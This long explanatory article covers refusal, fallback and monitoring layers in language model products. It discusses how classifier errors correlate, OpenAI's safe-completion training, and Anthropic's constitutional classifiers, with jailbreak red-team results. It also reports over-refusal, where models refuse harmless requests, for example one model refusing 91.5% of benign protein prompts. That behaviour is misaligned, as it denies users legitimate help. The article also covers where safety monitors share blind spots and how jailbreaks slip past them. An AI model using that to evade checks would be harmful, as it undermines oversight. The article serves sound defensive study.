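# Refusal, fallback and monitoring in deployed language model products: how they interact and where they fail

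## How refusal, fallback and monitoring fit together in one product

A language model product, such as a shop's chat assistant or a coding tool, consists of a language model and the software around it. Some of that software handles requests the product should not fulfil and answers it should not show. Refusal is the decision to withhold an answer. Fallback is what the product does instead of answering normally. Monitoring means that software or people check the product's traffic, both during use and afterwards.

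A refusal can come from the model or from a separate classifier. In a model refusal, the model declines in its own words because it was trained or instructed to. In a classifier block, an automated system labels a request or an answer as not allowed, and the product withholds the answer whatever the model would have said. Many products use both. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that Google DeepMind developed for its Gemini models. The paper says this extra layer is needed because current training does not make models refuse harmful requests robustly enough.

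### The path of a request

Suppose a pharmacy chain offers a chat assistant built on a model rented through a cloud provider, and a customer asks how much of a common painkiller is too much. The customer may be a worried parent or someone thinking of suicide. The pharmacy is invented, but the signals its software receives are taken from real services.

The pharmacy's own code handles the question first. If the code blocks the question, for instance because the customer has sent too many messages, it never reaches the cloud provider or the model's developer. Otherwise the code adds a system prompt (the pharmacy's standing instructions to the model) and sends everything on. A classifier then typically checks the text before the model starts to write. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) describes a classifier in this position as the first line of defence in production services. The check is synchronous, meaning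 it must finish before the customer sees anything.

If the input check blocks the question, the model writes nothing, and what the pharmacy's code receives depends on the supplier. Azure OpenAI, the service through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models, returns an error with HTTP status 400, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, returns the success status 200 with an empty answer and a field that reads "refusal", according to its *Refusals and fallback*. Code written for one convention will mishandle the other. For example, a program that checks only for errors would treat Anthropic's refusal as a successful answer and might show the customer an empty speech bubble. The customer doesn't see these codes, only the message the pharmacy programmed for a blocked question, or perhaps a generic failure notice if it didn't program one.

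If the question passes, the model answers or declines. A model refusal is ordinary text, so the pharmacy's code will normally treat it as an answer and show the customer an apology. This makes a refusal by the model easy to confuse with a block by the filter. In April 2026 a builder complained on Microsoft's support forum of getting "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request" when users tried to book medical appointments, although he had set the violence and self-harm filters to their least strict level (Mujtaba (2026), in *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*). He thought the filter was at fault. The complaint does not establish the cause, but Azure's filter ordinarily returns an error when it blocks a prompt, so the apology looks more like the model's own refusal, in which case no filter setting would have helped.

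An operator who controls the whole pipeline can more easily tell the guardrail's refusals from the model's own. A guardrail that blocks a request usually replaces the model's answer with a fixed message, so the operator can count exact copies of that message and then count the model's refusals among the remaining responses. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) did this in *0%, 45%, or 99%* and found that the guardrail produced none, just under half or nearly all of the refusals, depending on the test condition. This split doesn't measure how much harm the guardrail prevented, because the model might have refused the blocked requests too.

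The answer then goes through an output check, which can run on the finished text or on pieces of it as the model writes. When Azure's filter blocks a finished answer, the application normally receives no text, only a marker that the filter blocked the answer. If the application streams the answer (shows it as it is written), the customer may already have read the beginning before the filter stops it. Anthropic tells builders to treat such a fragment as incomplete and discard it.

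Builders can also choose an asynchronous check, which runs while or after the customer reads. This makes the product feel faster, but a harmful answer may appear on the screen before the check finishes. Microsoft's *Content streaming* advises builders to keep the synchronous default if their application cannot take back text it has shown. In either mode, the pharmacy's code displays the answer and is the last component that can withhold it.

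After the customer sees an answer, the companies involved may keep logs, which software or staff may review. Microsoft, for example, runs abuse monitoring on Azure OpenAI separately from the content filter. Review at this stage is too late to stop the answer, but it can lead to account-level enforcement, meaning a restriction or ban after repeated or serious flags. It can also lead to escalation, where someone passes the case to a person or body able to act on it, such as a reviewer, a parent or the police. The customer may receive a warning, find the account closed, or never learn of the review.

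### What takes the place of the answer

The simplest fallback is a fixed message, which is predictable but nearly useless to the worried parent. A partial answer is more helpful. The model might explain that the limit on the packet is there for a reason and give the number of a poison information line, without discussing lethal amounts. When a developer trains a model to give as much help as a safety policy allows, the result is called safe completion. A third option is a fallback model, which answers after the requested model is blocked. Anthropic, for example, lets builders pass requests that Claude Fable 5's classifiers decline to another Claude model. Finally, the product can hand the conversation to a person, in this case a pharmacist.

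Each of these fallbacks depends on information from monitoring. If a user is handed over to a pharmacist at three in the morning and none is on duty, the user just gets a fixed message. The right fallback also depends on why the check fired, which an error code alone may not reveal. The same block might call for a poison line, a crisis line or just an apology.

A classifier can also crash, time out or return something unreadable, and the builder has to decide in advance what happens then. The system can fail open, which lets the request through unchecked, or fail closed, which blocks it. *Countermind* (2025), a proposed security architecture, describes this as a choice between availability and security, and opts to fail closed. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a filter that keeps programmers from sending confidential material to a coding assistant, also blocks the request if there is a delay of more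 than ten seconds, a network failure or an unclear verdict, on the grounds that a leak is irreversible whereas a false alarm only annoys a developer. Azure's filter fails open, letting the request complete unfiltered with an error note attached.

The PolicyGuard reasoning does not apply to every product. If the pharmacy product fails closed, a person in danger may get an error message, so blocking is only as safe as the fallback shown instead. An asynchronous check can hardly fail closed, because the text is already on the screen before anyone knows the check is late.

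### Why most flags are false

A classifier can flag a harmless request or answer (a false positive) or let a harmful one pass (a false negative). When harm is rare, most of what even a very accurate classifier flags is harmless.

Take an invented product with 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. That gives 95 correct flags and about 1,000 wrong ones (0.1% of 999,900), or 1,095 in all, of which 8.7% are right. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of requests that are harmful, $r$ the share of those that the classifier catches and $f$ the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags, the proportion of flags that are right, called the precision, is

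$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

Catching more harmful requests barely changes this precision. Even if the classifier caught all 100, only 9.1% of its flags would be correct. Cutting the false-positive rate tenfold instead, to 0.01%, would raise precision to about 49%.

Published evaluations tend to use far higher rates of harm than this, and even there many alerts are false. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting AI agents that depart from their task, has a test set in which 8.1% of cases are bad. Its best detector caught 95.4% of them with a false-positive rate of 5.6%, so 60% of its alerts were right. A simpler detector flagged 78% of harmless cases, and only 8.9% of its alerts were right. If only one case in 10,000 were bad and the error rates stayed the same, about one in 590 of the better detector's alerts would be right. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models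 can foresee an unethical action. When 8% of cases were bad, no model caught at least three quarters of them while getting 70% of its flags right.

How much this matters depends on what a flag triggers. If a flag blocks the request, the invented product refuses one harmless request in a thousand, which many companies would accept. If it sends the case to a reviewer who needs five minutes for each one, finding 95 harmful requests takes 91 hours. If it triggered a call to the police, more than nine calls in ten would concern people who had asked for nothing harmful.

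One response is to use an early flag only to trigger a closer check. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of such a cascade at Anthropic. It ran on live traffic in a shadow deployment, where the system issues verdicts without enforcing them. A first stage that uses little compute sent about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier, and the two together marked 0.05% of traffic for refusal. That 0.05% includes both correct and mistaken refusals, so it is an upper limit on false positives as a share of traffic, but it doesn't show what fraction of the refusals were correct.

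Another response is to act on accounts only after repeated flags. This helps only to the extent that false positives are independent of one another. Suppose 50,000 people sent the million requests, twenty each. If false positives were spread randomly, only about nine people would get two or more, so a second flag would be good evidence of misuse. But Anthropic warns that legitimate cybersecurity work can trigger its cyber classifier, and someone who does that work all day will be flagged repeatedly. Assuming independent errors also causes trouble when companies stack safeguards.

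### Why two layers need not multiply their protection

The argument for using several layers is usually called defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) connects it with the Swiss cheese model of accidents, in which harm gets through only where the holes in all the slices line up. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that the miss rate of the whole system is the product of the layers' miss rates, provided that the layers fail independently.

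Suppose the model wrongly answers 10% of harmful requests and the classifier misses 5%. If the errors are independent, both fail on 0.5%. If the model answers every harmful request that the classifier misses, both fail on 5%, ten times as many. In that case, adding the classifier still halves the share of harmful requests that get through, from 10% to 5%, but the model's refusals stop none of the requests that the classifier misses.

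Real pairs fall somewhere between, and Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula. For two layers with miss rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ that see the same input, the joint miss rate is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. With $\rho = 0$ the second term vanishes and the simple product remains. With the miss rates above, complete overlap corresponds to a correlation of about 0.69; it cannot reach 1 because the two layers do not miss equally often.

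Several 2026 studies have measured how much safeguards' misses overlap. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested a set of safeguards on 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, 560 of which they should have blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of those 560. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but the measured rate was 5.2%. Using a judge from a different company did not clearly help. Across all pairs of judges, the median correlation was 0.43 when only an outright block counted as a catch. With that correlation and the invented miss rates of 10% and 5%, the formula gives a joint miss rate of 3.3%, which is closer to the worst case of 5% than to the product of 0.5%.

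Yang did much better by pairing one of the judges with a safeguard that works on a different principle, a layer of 174 fixed text-matching rules. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% predicted if their errors were independent. This is encouraging, but the tests meant to establish independence did not succeed, so the study shows only that no dependence appeared in this sample. The rule layer also missed 52.9% of a set of cases its rules did not target, which is far too many even if its errors are independent of the judge's. No one in the study adapted their behaviour to get past the safeguards.

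The overlap between a model's refusals and the classifiers in front of it matters more directly for a chat product. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) sampled a model's answers to 647 harmful requests, in several wordings, and checked which requests seven monitors flagged. Each monitor flagged refused requests 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as answered ones. Flagging a request that the model would refuse anyway adds little. Fifteen of the 21 possible pairs of monitors missed the same requests more often than independent errors would predict. Karne also tested pairs that flagged a request if either monitor did. With the combined false-positive rate held to 1%, no pair beat the best single monitor.

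A classifier's overall catch rate of 95% can therefore mislead, because it doesn't show how many of the harmful requests the model would answer are stopped. In the invented product, the model would answer ten of the 100 harmful requests, and the classifier may stop nearly all of those ten or only five. Nobody can tell which from production logs, because the model never answers a request that the input check has blocked. Someone has to run the blocked requests through the model separately, as Karne did with a test set.

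It is less clear why the errors coincide. Karne attributes much of the overlap to a shared cue, since both the model and the monitors treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. In support of this, training one monitor on the same requests in blunter and softer wordings raised its catch rate from 24% to 89% on requests that the model answers. However, the retraining experiments centred on one protected model and on single English messages. Another explanation is that some cases are hard for every safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute 71% of the association among most of their pairs to this shared difficulty, but they used older open models and an attacker who adapted to each defence. In Yang's data, the share ranged from about 32% to 62% depending on the measure of difficulty, so a single figure is not reliable.

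Some evidence suggests that layers overlap less when they read different things. Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe, a small classifier that reads the protected model's internal activity, with separate classifiers that read only text. On a collection of attempted attacks, the probe's scores were less correlated with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores were with each other. But reading internal activity doesn't guarantee that a probe will catch what the model misses. The probes in Karne's test had the same blind spot as the model they were reading.

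False positives also accumulate across layers. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards separately and estimated that the full stack would refuse 60% of harmless benchmark prompts, but it refused 83%. Layers run in sequence, and one that alters the prompt changes the next layer's input, so testing layers separately can give misleading estimates of both false positives and false negatives.

How a company counts requests for human review can matter as much as the correlation. One of Yang's judges often returned "review", which asks for a human decision. It missed 1.4% of the cases it should have blocked if those verdicts count as catches, and 9.8% if they count as misses. Which figure is right depends on whether anyone is there to review those cases.

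### Who controls which layer

Up to three companies share the work. The model developer trains the model, sometimes a cloud provider hosts it, and the application builder makes the product that people use.

| Layer | Model developer | Cloud provider | Application builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model refusal | Trains the model to decline | Chooses which models to offer | Writes the system prompt |
| Input and output checks | May run its own classifiers | May run a filter and set its defaults | Adjusts the filter where the provider allows it; can add checks |
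| Fallback | May offer a fallback model | Returns an error or a marked answer | Writes the message, picks the fallback model, staffs the handover |
| Accounts | Can restrict its direct customers | Can restrict the builder | Can restrict or contact the individual user |

In a consumer product such as ChatGPT, one company may fill all three roles. Where the roles are split between companies, the builder answers to its customers for behaviour that it only partly controls. Microsoft says that Azure's filter blocks content of medium severity and above by default, in both prompts and answers. Builders can create their own filter with other thresholds and attach it to their model, as Varshney (2025) explained on Microsoft's support forum, but they do not control the underlying classifier. When a builder asked on the same forum for a history of changes to the classifier, Bedhiafi (2025), a volunteer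 moderator, replied that no public changelog existed and that Microsoft did not always announce updates.

A change to the provider's safety classifier can look like a fault in the builder's own product. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes how one such change caused a tool for authorised security testing to refuse work it had done the week before, even though its makers had not touched the code. *Agentic Security* proposes running a fixed set of test prompts at the start of every job to detect classifier changes before anyone draws conclusions from the refusals.

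The cloud provider and the pharmacy also know different things about the user. The provider sees traffic from the pharmacy's account and may not know which customer asked about painkillers. The pharmacy may have the customer's name and telephone number, but its staff can use them only if they learn of the flag. If the only sign is a filter error in a server log, they won't learn of it unless someone at the pharmacy has set up an alert.

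## GPT-5's safe completions: a partial answer in place of a refusal

The innermost safeguard in a product is the model's decision to refuse. OpenAI changed how it trains models to make that decision with GPT-5, released in August 2025. It had trained earlier models to either answer in full or refuse, but it trained GPT-5 to give safe completions, which are sometimes only partial answers. This makes the model more useful to people with innocent questions, but it also makes it harder to detect, in the surrounding software, when the model has withheld something.

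### Refusal training and dual-use questions

In refusal training, a developer rewards a model for complying with safe requests and declining unsafe ones. The decision depends on the request and its apparent intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), the OpenAI paper that introduced safe completions, reports that under the company's earlier policy on illicit behaviour, models refused any prompt that sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or came too close to doing so. This works when someone says they plan to commit a crime, but it works badly for dual-use questions, which have both innocent and harmful uses. Their wording often reveals little about intent, and a model that can only comply or refuse cannot give just the harmless part of an answer.

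Yuan and colleagues illustrate the problem with two prompts asking for the same technical details about setting off fireworks from a distance. The first reads like an engineering exercise, and OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered it in full, with figures. The second asks more bluntly how to do it, and o3 refused in one sentence. Neither prompt states a purpose, so the difference in o3's responses came from the phrasing.

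Refusal-trained models also refuse harmless requests that only look dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. XSTest, the first benchmark for this over-refusal, used 250 handwritten safe prompts. OR-Bench later expanded this to 80,000 prompts and found that, across 32 models, those with stronger safety alignment tended to over-refuse more. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) added conversations of several turns. Among the models it tested, DeepSeek-R1 over-refused least but also complied most often with unsafe prompts, while Qwen2-VL did the reverse. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that safety training for open reasoning models still faces this trade-off. One existing method rarely refused harmless requests but gave limited protection, while another protected well but often refused harmless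 requests.

More recently, *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), from the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, measured refusals with 47 sets of three prompts about protein design. Within a set the task stays the same and only the target changes, from an ordinary human protein (benign) to one from a dangerous pathogen (borderline) to a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled organism (dual-use). In May 2026 the refusal rates of 19 models on these prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. A high refusal rate is weak evidence that a model refuses the right things. Kimi K2.6 had the highest rate, but it refused 91.5% of benign prompts and 95.3% of dual-use ones, so its refusals hardly depended on the risk. Grok 4.20 refused 3.0% of benign prompts and 81.7% of dual-use ones.

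### How OpenAI trains safe completions

OpenAI's new method assesses the answer rather than the request, which required a new policy. For illicit behaviour, the policy now restricts "meaningful facilitation", which means responses that would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. Detailed procedures and troubleshooting can fall under this restriction, but general information usually does not. However, if users say plainly that they want to cause harm, the model should decline to give even general information that the policy would otherwise allow.

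Training has two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example answers. OpenAI takes a safety-related prompt, adds the relevant policy and an instruction to consult it, and has a reasoning model write out its reasoning and an answer. That answer can take one of three forms:

- a direct answer, if the request is harmless;
- high-level guidance without operational detail, if the policy restricts the content but does not ban it outright;
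- a refusal with a brief reason and constructive alternatives, if the model can't safely help even in part.

Another model with access to the policy filters out examples with unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains on the original prompts without the policy text, so the model being trained learns to recall and apply the policy on its own. In one published example, a user asks whether they could pay for gum and walk out with earbuds in their bag. The model declines to help, explains that this is illegal and suggests saving up for a pair.

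The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and receives a score for each. For answer $i$, the reward is

$$r_i = h_i \cdot s_i,$$

where $s_i$ is a safety score and $h_i$ a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation of the policy gets a safety score of 0, a fully compliant answer gets 1, and a borderline or minor violation gets something in between. The helpfulness score is high if the answer does what the user asked, or if it helps indirectly, for instance by explaining the refusal well and offering useful alternatives. Because the scores are multiplied, a dangerous answer earns nothing however useful it is, and a bare refusal earns little however safe it is.

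A novelist, a worried car owner or a thief might ask which methods car thieves find most effective. Yuan and colleagues give this as an example of a question that the new policy lets a model answer only with a broad overview of commonly known methods. The answers and scores below are invented.

| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer: tools and step-by-step instructions for a particular make of car | 0 | 1 | 0 |
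| Refusal: "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Safe completion: thieves look for keys left inside, exploit keyless entry or tow the car away; a steering lock and a shielded key pouch help; instructions for the methods are left out | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Refusal training would have pushed the model towards one of the first two rows, while the new reward favours the third. But the published rule doesn't make safety an absolute limit, so an answer with slightly too much detail might score 0.8 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, and its reward of 0.8 would be higher than that of the fully compliant overview. OpenAI describes the aim as helpfulness within strict safety constraints. Whether training achieves that depends on how much the safety grader deducts for minor violations, which Yuan and colleagues do not report.

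### The comparison with refusal-trained models

In a controlled experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that were meant to differ only in the type of safety training. They also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering. The second comparison is more realistic but harder to interpret, because the released models differ in many other ways.

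The test set contained about 9,000 anonymised, safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, two thirds of them about illicit activity. Each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model labelled the intent of each prompt as benign, dual-use or malicious, marked each answer safe or unsafe under OpenAI's policy, and rated the safe answers for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

In the controlled experiment, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety on benign and malicious prompts about the same. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts, and by more than one point on malicious ones. Of the two released models, GPT-5 Thinking was safer and more helpful for all three types of intent. Its safety advantage was 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Since the controlled experiment showed no such gain on malicious prompts,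 GPT-5's other improvements may explain much of the 10-point difference.

A model can score higher on helpfulness for malicious prompts by refusing more constructively, without helping with the malicious part. On the grader's scale, a bare refusal scores 1, a refusal with some safety education scores 2, and one with concrete alternatives can score 3.

The controlled experiment also showed a small loss of safety on malicious prompts about illicit activity. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures are probably mild, because unsafe answers from the safe-completion models tended to be less harmful overall. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled experiment, the two versions were equally safe on these prompts, but the safe-completion version scored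 about half a point higher on helpfulness.

OpenAI wrote the policy and the grading instructions, so it matters whether outsiders agree. Human reviewers compared answers to 2,000 of the prompts, all about illicit behaviour, without seeing the policy. In the controlled experiment, they judged 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. The pattern was similar for the released models, where reviewers judged 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers safe, against 85% of o3's. Reviewers still considered about one in ten answers from the safe-completion model and GPT-5 Thinking unsafe or borderline unsafe, though the prompts were far riskier than ordinary traffic.

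### Why software may miss a partial answer

When the pharmacy's assistant gives only a partial answer to the painkiller question, the pharmacy's code may have no way to detect that the model withheld anything.

OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a guide for developers who need answers in a fixed format, describes two relevant fields. One, called "refusal", contains the model's explanation when it refuses. The other gives the reason the text ended: "stop" for a normal ending, "length" if the answer ran too long, and "content_filter" if a filter cut it off. The guide describes no signal for an answer that ends normally but deliberately leaves something out. A safe completion would presumably arrive with an empty refusal field and the value "stop", just like a full answer, though OpenAI doesn't say so.

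Even complete refusals don't always fill the refusal field. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* presented the field as a way for developers to detect refusals in code. But in a thread on OpenAI's forum titled *All "refusal" keys are null, even if refusal is true*, developers found that the field stayed empty when the model replied in ordinary text, "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that." One of them eventually got the field filled by requiring a strict format, but that did not always work. When the format allowed only a word count, the model apparently answered a prompt it would not follow with a count of zero, and no refusal was recorded. These were informal tests of 2024 models, and current models may behave differently.

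If partial answers look like full ones, a monitor that counts refusals would show a drop after a switch to a safe-completion model, and the builder couldn't tell from the count whether the model had become more permissive or had begun giving partial answers. Software that retries refused requests elsewhere, as builders can do with the refusal codes from Claude Fable 5's classifiers, would get no signal to retry. A system that looks for accounts with many refusals might overlook someone who probes the model's limits and gets an overview each time instead of a refusal.

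Searching the text for signs of refusal helps only partly, because a partial answer has no fixed wording, unlike a guardrail's block message. Weidener and colleagues compared a program that searches for refusal phrases with a panel of three language model judges. The two methods agreed in 97.3% of 150 cases, and in all four disagreements the program missed a hedged refusal.

Partial answers are harder to classify than hedged refusals. In the same study, nine of 18 frontier models refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts but gave partial answers to at least a tenth of them. The judges found a safety-related reason in only 32.4% of these models' 540 partial answers. The rest may have been incomplete for other reasons, such as missing information or limited ability, or may not have included the real reason. The judges' definition of a partial answer also required explicit hedging or caveats,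 so they may have counted answers that left material out without saying so as full answers.

A builder could have a second model rate a sample of answers for completeness, much as OpenAI's grader rated helpfulness. This would show that something is missing but not necessarily why. The builder could also add a field for withheld content to the answer format and tell the model to fill it in. OpenAI recommends a similar approach for inputs that don't suit the format, which is to tell the model to return empty values or a set sentence. The field for withheld content would depend on the model accurately reporting what it left out for safety reasons.

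### Two objections to partial answers

One objection is that partial help can still be misused. Unlike a refusal, an overview tells a car thief where to start, and he can ask follow-up questions. OpenAI answers that its policy rules out any response that would make the crime materially easier. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* adds that the training makes models more conservative even when they comply, so their remaining mistakes are less severe. The severity results support this for individual answers. But the reward scores one final answer at a time, and the tests did not measure what a person could piece together from several permitted answers.

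*ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the refusal boundary but steers the model towards explaining its refusals and suggesting constructive alternatives. This more cautious approach reduces the risk from partial help, but the model still has to decide which dual-use requests to refuse, which was the original difficulty with refusal training.

The other objection is that users may not know what the model left out. A licensed fireworks technician would notice that an answer contained no electrical values, but a novice might take a general answer for a complete one and act on it. OpenAI can point out that its reward for indirect helpfulness gives credit for transparent refusals. GPT-5's answer to the fireworks question, for example, begins by listing the kinds of detail it won't provide. But the reward doesn't require this disclosure. An overview that never mentions its omissions could still score well on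 helpfulness because it appears to do what the user asked. Yuan and colleagues report no measure of whether readers noticed what was missing.

### The method in 2026

OpenAI still builds its safety evaluations around safe completions. The primary metric in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published in September 2026 with its new flagship model, is the "safe completion rate", which measures how often the model's responses and actions comply with OpenAI's safety policies. A bare refusal would normally pass too, so a high rate does not show that the model gives useful partial answers. OpenAI measures refusals of legitimate requests separately, and reports that Astra balances safety and over-refusal better than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. It also reports fewer excessive or judgmental caveats. The tests use deliberately difficult conversations and leave out the product's other safeguards, so they describe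 the model's behaviour rather than a typical ChatGPT user's experience.

An outside test of GPT-5.5, a successor to GPT-5, found a less favourable trade-off in May 2026. Weidener and colleagues reported that the model refused 57.9% of their benign protein-design prompts, a higher rate than the 51.9% for borderline prompts. It directly refused 87.2% of dual-use prompts and partially answered only 6.8%. At least in this field, the model mostly refused where a safe completion might have been possible. However, the study counted blocks by a provider's filter as refusals, so the figures do not show how many refusals came from the model's training.

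OpenAI has also extended the method to agents, which act through other software as well as writing answers. The evaluation covers an agent's actions as well as its final message, because a cautious message does little good if the agent has already done the harmful part. Another set of tests checks stricter limits for users whom OpenAI knows or predicts to be under 18.

Some of OpenAI's safeguards now use information beyond the current request. One, called safety context, combines warning signs from several conversations. This partly addresses the worry about follow-up questions, although OpenAI reports testing it only on conversations about self-harm and violence. OpenAI also trained Astra so that it can be set to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. A reviewer who tests only from an unflagged account would therefore not see the stricter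 behaviour.

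## Anthropic's constitutional classifiers: what the tests measured

Safe completions depend on the model's own judgement, so a user who misleads the model may still get a full answer. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers work separately from that judgement. The company built them to stop jailbreaks (prompting methods that get round a model's safeguards), especially universal jailbreaks, which work on most of the forbidden questions in a subject. Its published tests cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

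### From a written list to a classifier

The "constitution" is a plain-language list of what the classifier should block and what it should let through. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Constitutional Classifiers* and printed the list they used for chemical weapons. The forbidden side covers acquiring, producing and weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals. The permitted side, which is longer, includes common medicines, household chemicals and school chemistry, but also crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as making a fake ID. The crime entries train the classifier to block only chemical weapons content and leave other harms to the model's training and other safeguards.

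Anthropic then turns the list into training examples. A version of Claude without safety training writes requests for each category, along with harmful and harmless answers, and another model filters out accidental refusals. Anthropic also translates and rewords the examples or recasts them in the style of known jailbreaks. It adds harmless text from contractors and trains language models on the whole collection to distinguish permitted content from prohibited content. Including examples from the permitted categories improved the classifiers' robustness by over 40%, probably because they mark the boundary more precisely.

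Anthropic changes the policy by editing the list, generating new examples and retraining the classifier. It did this in August 2026 with the biology classifier for Claude Fable 5.

### Stopping an answer midway

The 2025 system had separate classifiers for input and output. The output classifier read only the answer, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If $t_{1:k}$ are the first $k$ tokens and $y=1$ means that the complete answer is harmful, the output classifier estimates

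$$p(y=1 \mid t_{1:k})$$

after each token. The product stops the answer at the first token where this estimate exceeds a threshold. A single high score is therefore enough to end an answer, even if the rest would have been harmless.

This makes training awkward, because the label applies to the whole answer. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to something dangerous. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 50%. In the successor system, Cunningham and colleagues changed one component's training to give most weight to the places where the score is highest. A harmless opening then adds almost nothing to the training loss. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word would not stop an answer.

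An output classifier can also stop a harmful answer too late, after the user has seen harmful information. Sharma and colleagues checked for this in about 10,000 answers to attempted jailbreaks, of which their system blocked 96.7%. They cut each answer at the point where the output classifier would have stopped it and had a language model judge the text before the cut. In 117 cases, the user would already have seen harmful information. Counting those as failures, the system blocked about 95.5% of the answers in time.

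### The 2025 results

Sharma and colleagues tested two systems. Human testers attacked one of them, a prototype that covered all four kinds of weapon. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports answered all ten in even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, which was too much for it to be deployed.

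The better-known figures come from a later system that covered only chemical weapons and was tested with attacks generated by software. Each attack disguised one of ten forbidden questions in a way that Anthropic had kept out of the classifiers' training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of the attacks on its own and more than 95% with the classifiers. An attack counted as successful only if the answer covered at least a quarter of the topics in an unrestricted model's answer, so some attacks counted as blocked still got a partial answer.

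This comparison shows what the classifiers add to the model's own refusals. Anthropic announced that they cut the attacks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%. If the attacks that succeeded against the guarded model would also have succeeded against the unguarded one, the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that the model would have answered. Karne's monitors, by contrast, mostly flagged what the model already refused. The attacks were all variations on ten questions, so 95% is not an estimate of the share of harmful requests the classifiers would stop in ordinary use.

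On a sample of prompts from the human testers, 14% of attacks succeeded when the model relied on its training alone. Adding the prototype's input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. The output classifier therefore caught about three quarters of the attacks that got past the input classifier.

Sharma and colleagues measured false refusals by running the chemical-weapons system on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase was not statistically significant, and the sample was too small to estimate the rate precisely.

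The average over all traffic also understates how often harmless chemistry conversations are refused. Of 1,000 such conversations, the model refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, nine times the average increase. The classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder test for specialists. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes for the same level of protection. Covering more subjects probably makes false refusals more common, since an improved system covering all four kinds of weapon refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic.

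The classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, mostly from processing inputs (everything the model reads before it answers). In a sample of Claude.ai traffic, the average input was 19,323 tokens long and the average answer was 607, so the input classifier processed about 97% of the text.

### Judging the request and the answer together

Separate classifiers for requests and responses can each pass their half of an exchange that is harmful as a whole. The answer "No, you would need about twice that" could be about wallpaper or poison, and only the request shows which. Separate classifiers can also flag a harmless exchange, because a list of powders and temperatures may look alarming without the user's question about pottery glazes.

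Let $x$ be the request and $a$ the answer so far. The older system scores them separately and blocks the exchange if either $f(x)$ or $g(a)$ exceeds its threshold, so it lets through exchanges that are suspicious only when the request and answer are read together. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which computes a single score $h(x,a)$. It first scores the request alone, then scores the request and answer together as the answer grows. This required no new kind of training, because their existing input classifier already worked well on whole exchanges.

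In tests with paid attackers, the exchange classifier let through less than half as many serious jailbreaks per query as separate classifiers. It also used 50% more computing power, because a larger model now had to process the answers as well.

### The cost of a two-stage check

Anthropic offset that extra computation with a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little compute selects what to pass to one that needs more. Kramár and colleagues trace the idea to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images, in which a first layer that needed little compute quickly rejected most candidates.

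If the first check costs $c_1$ per request, the second costs $c_2$, and the first passes on a share $q$ of traffic, the average cost is

$$c_1 + q\,c_2.$$

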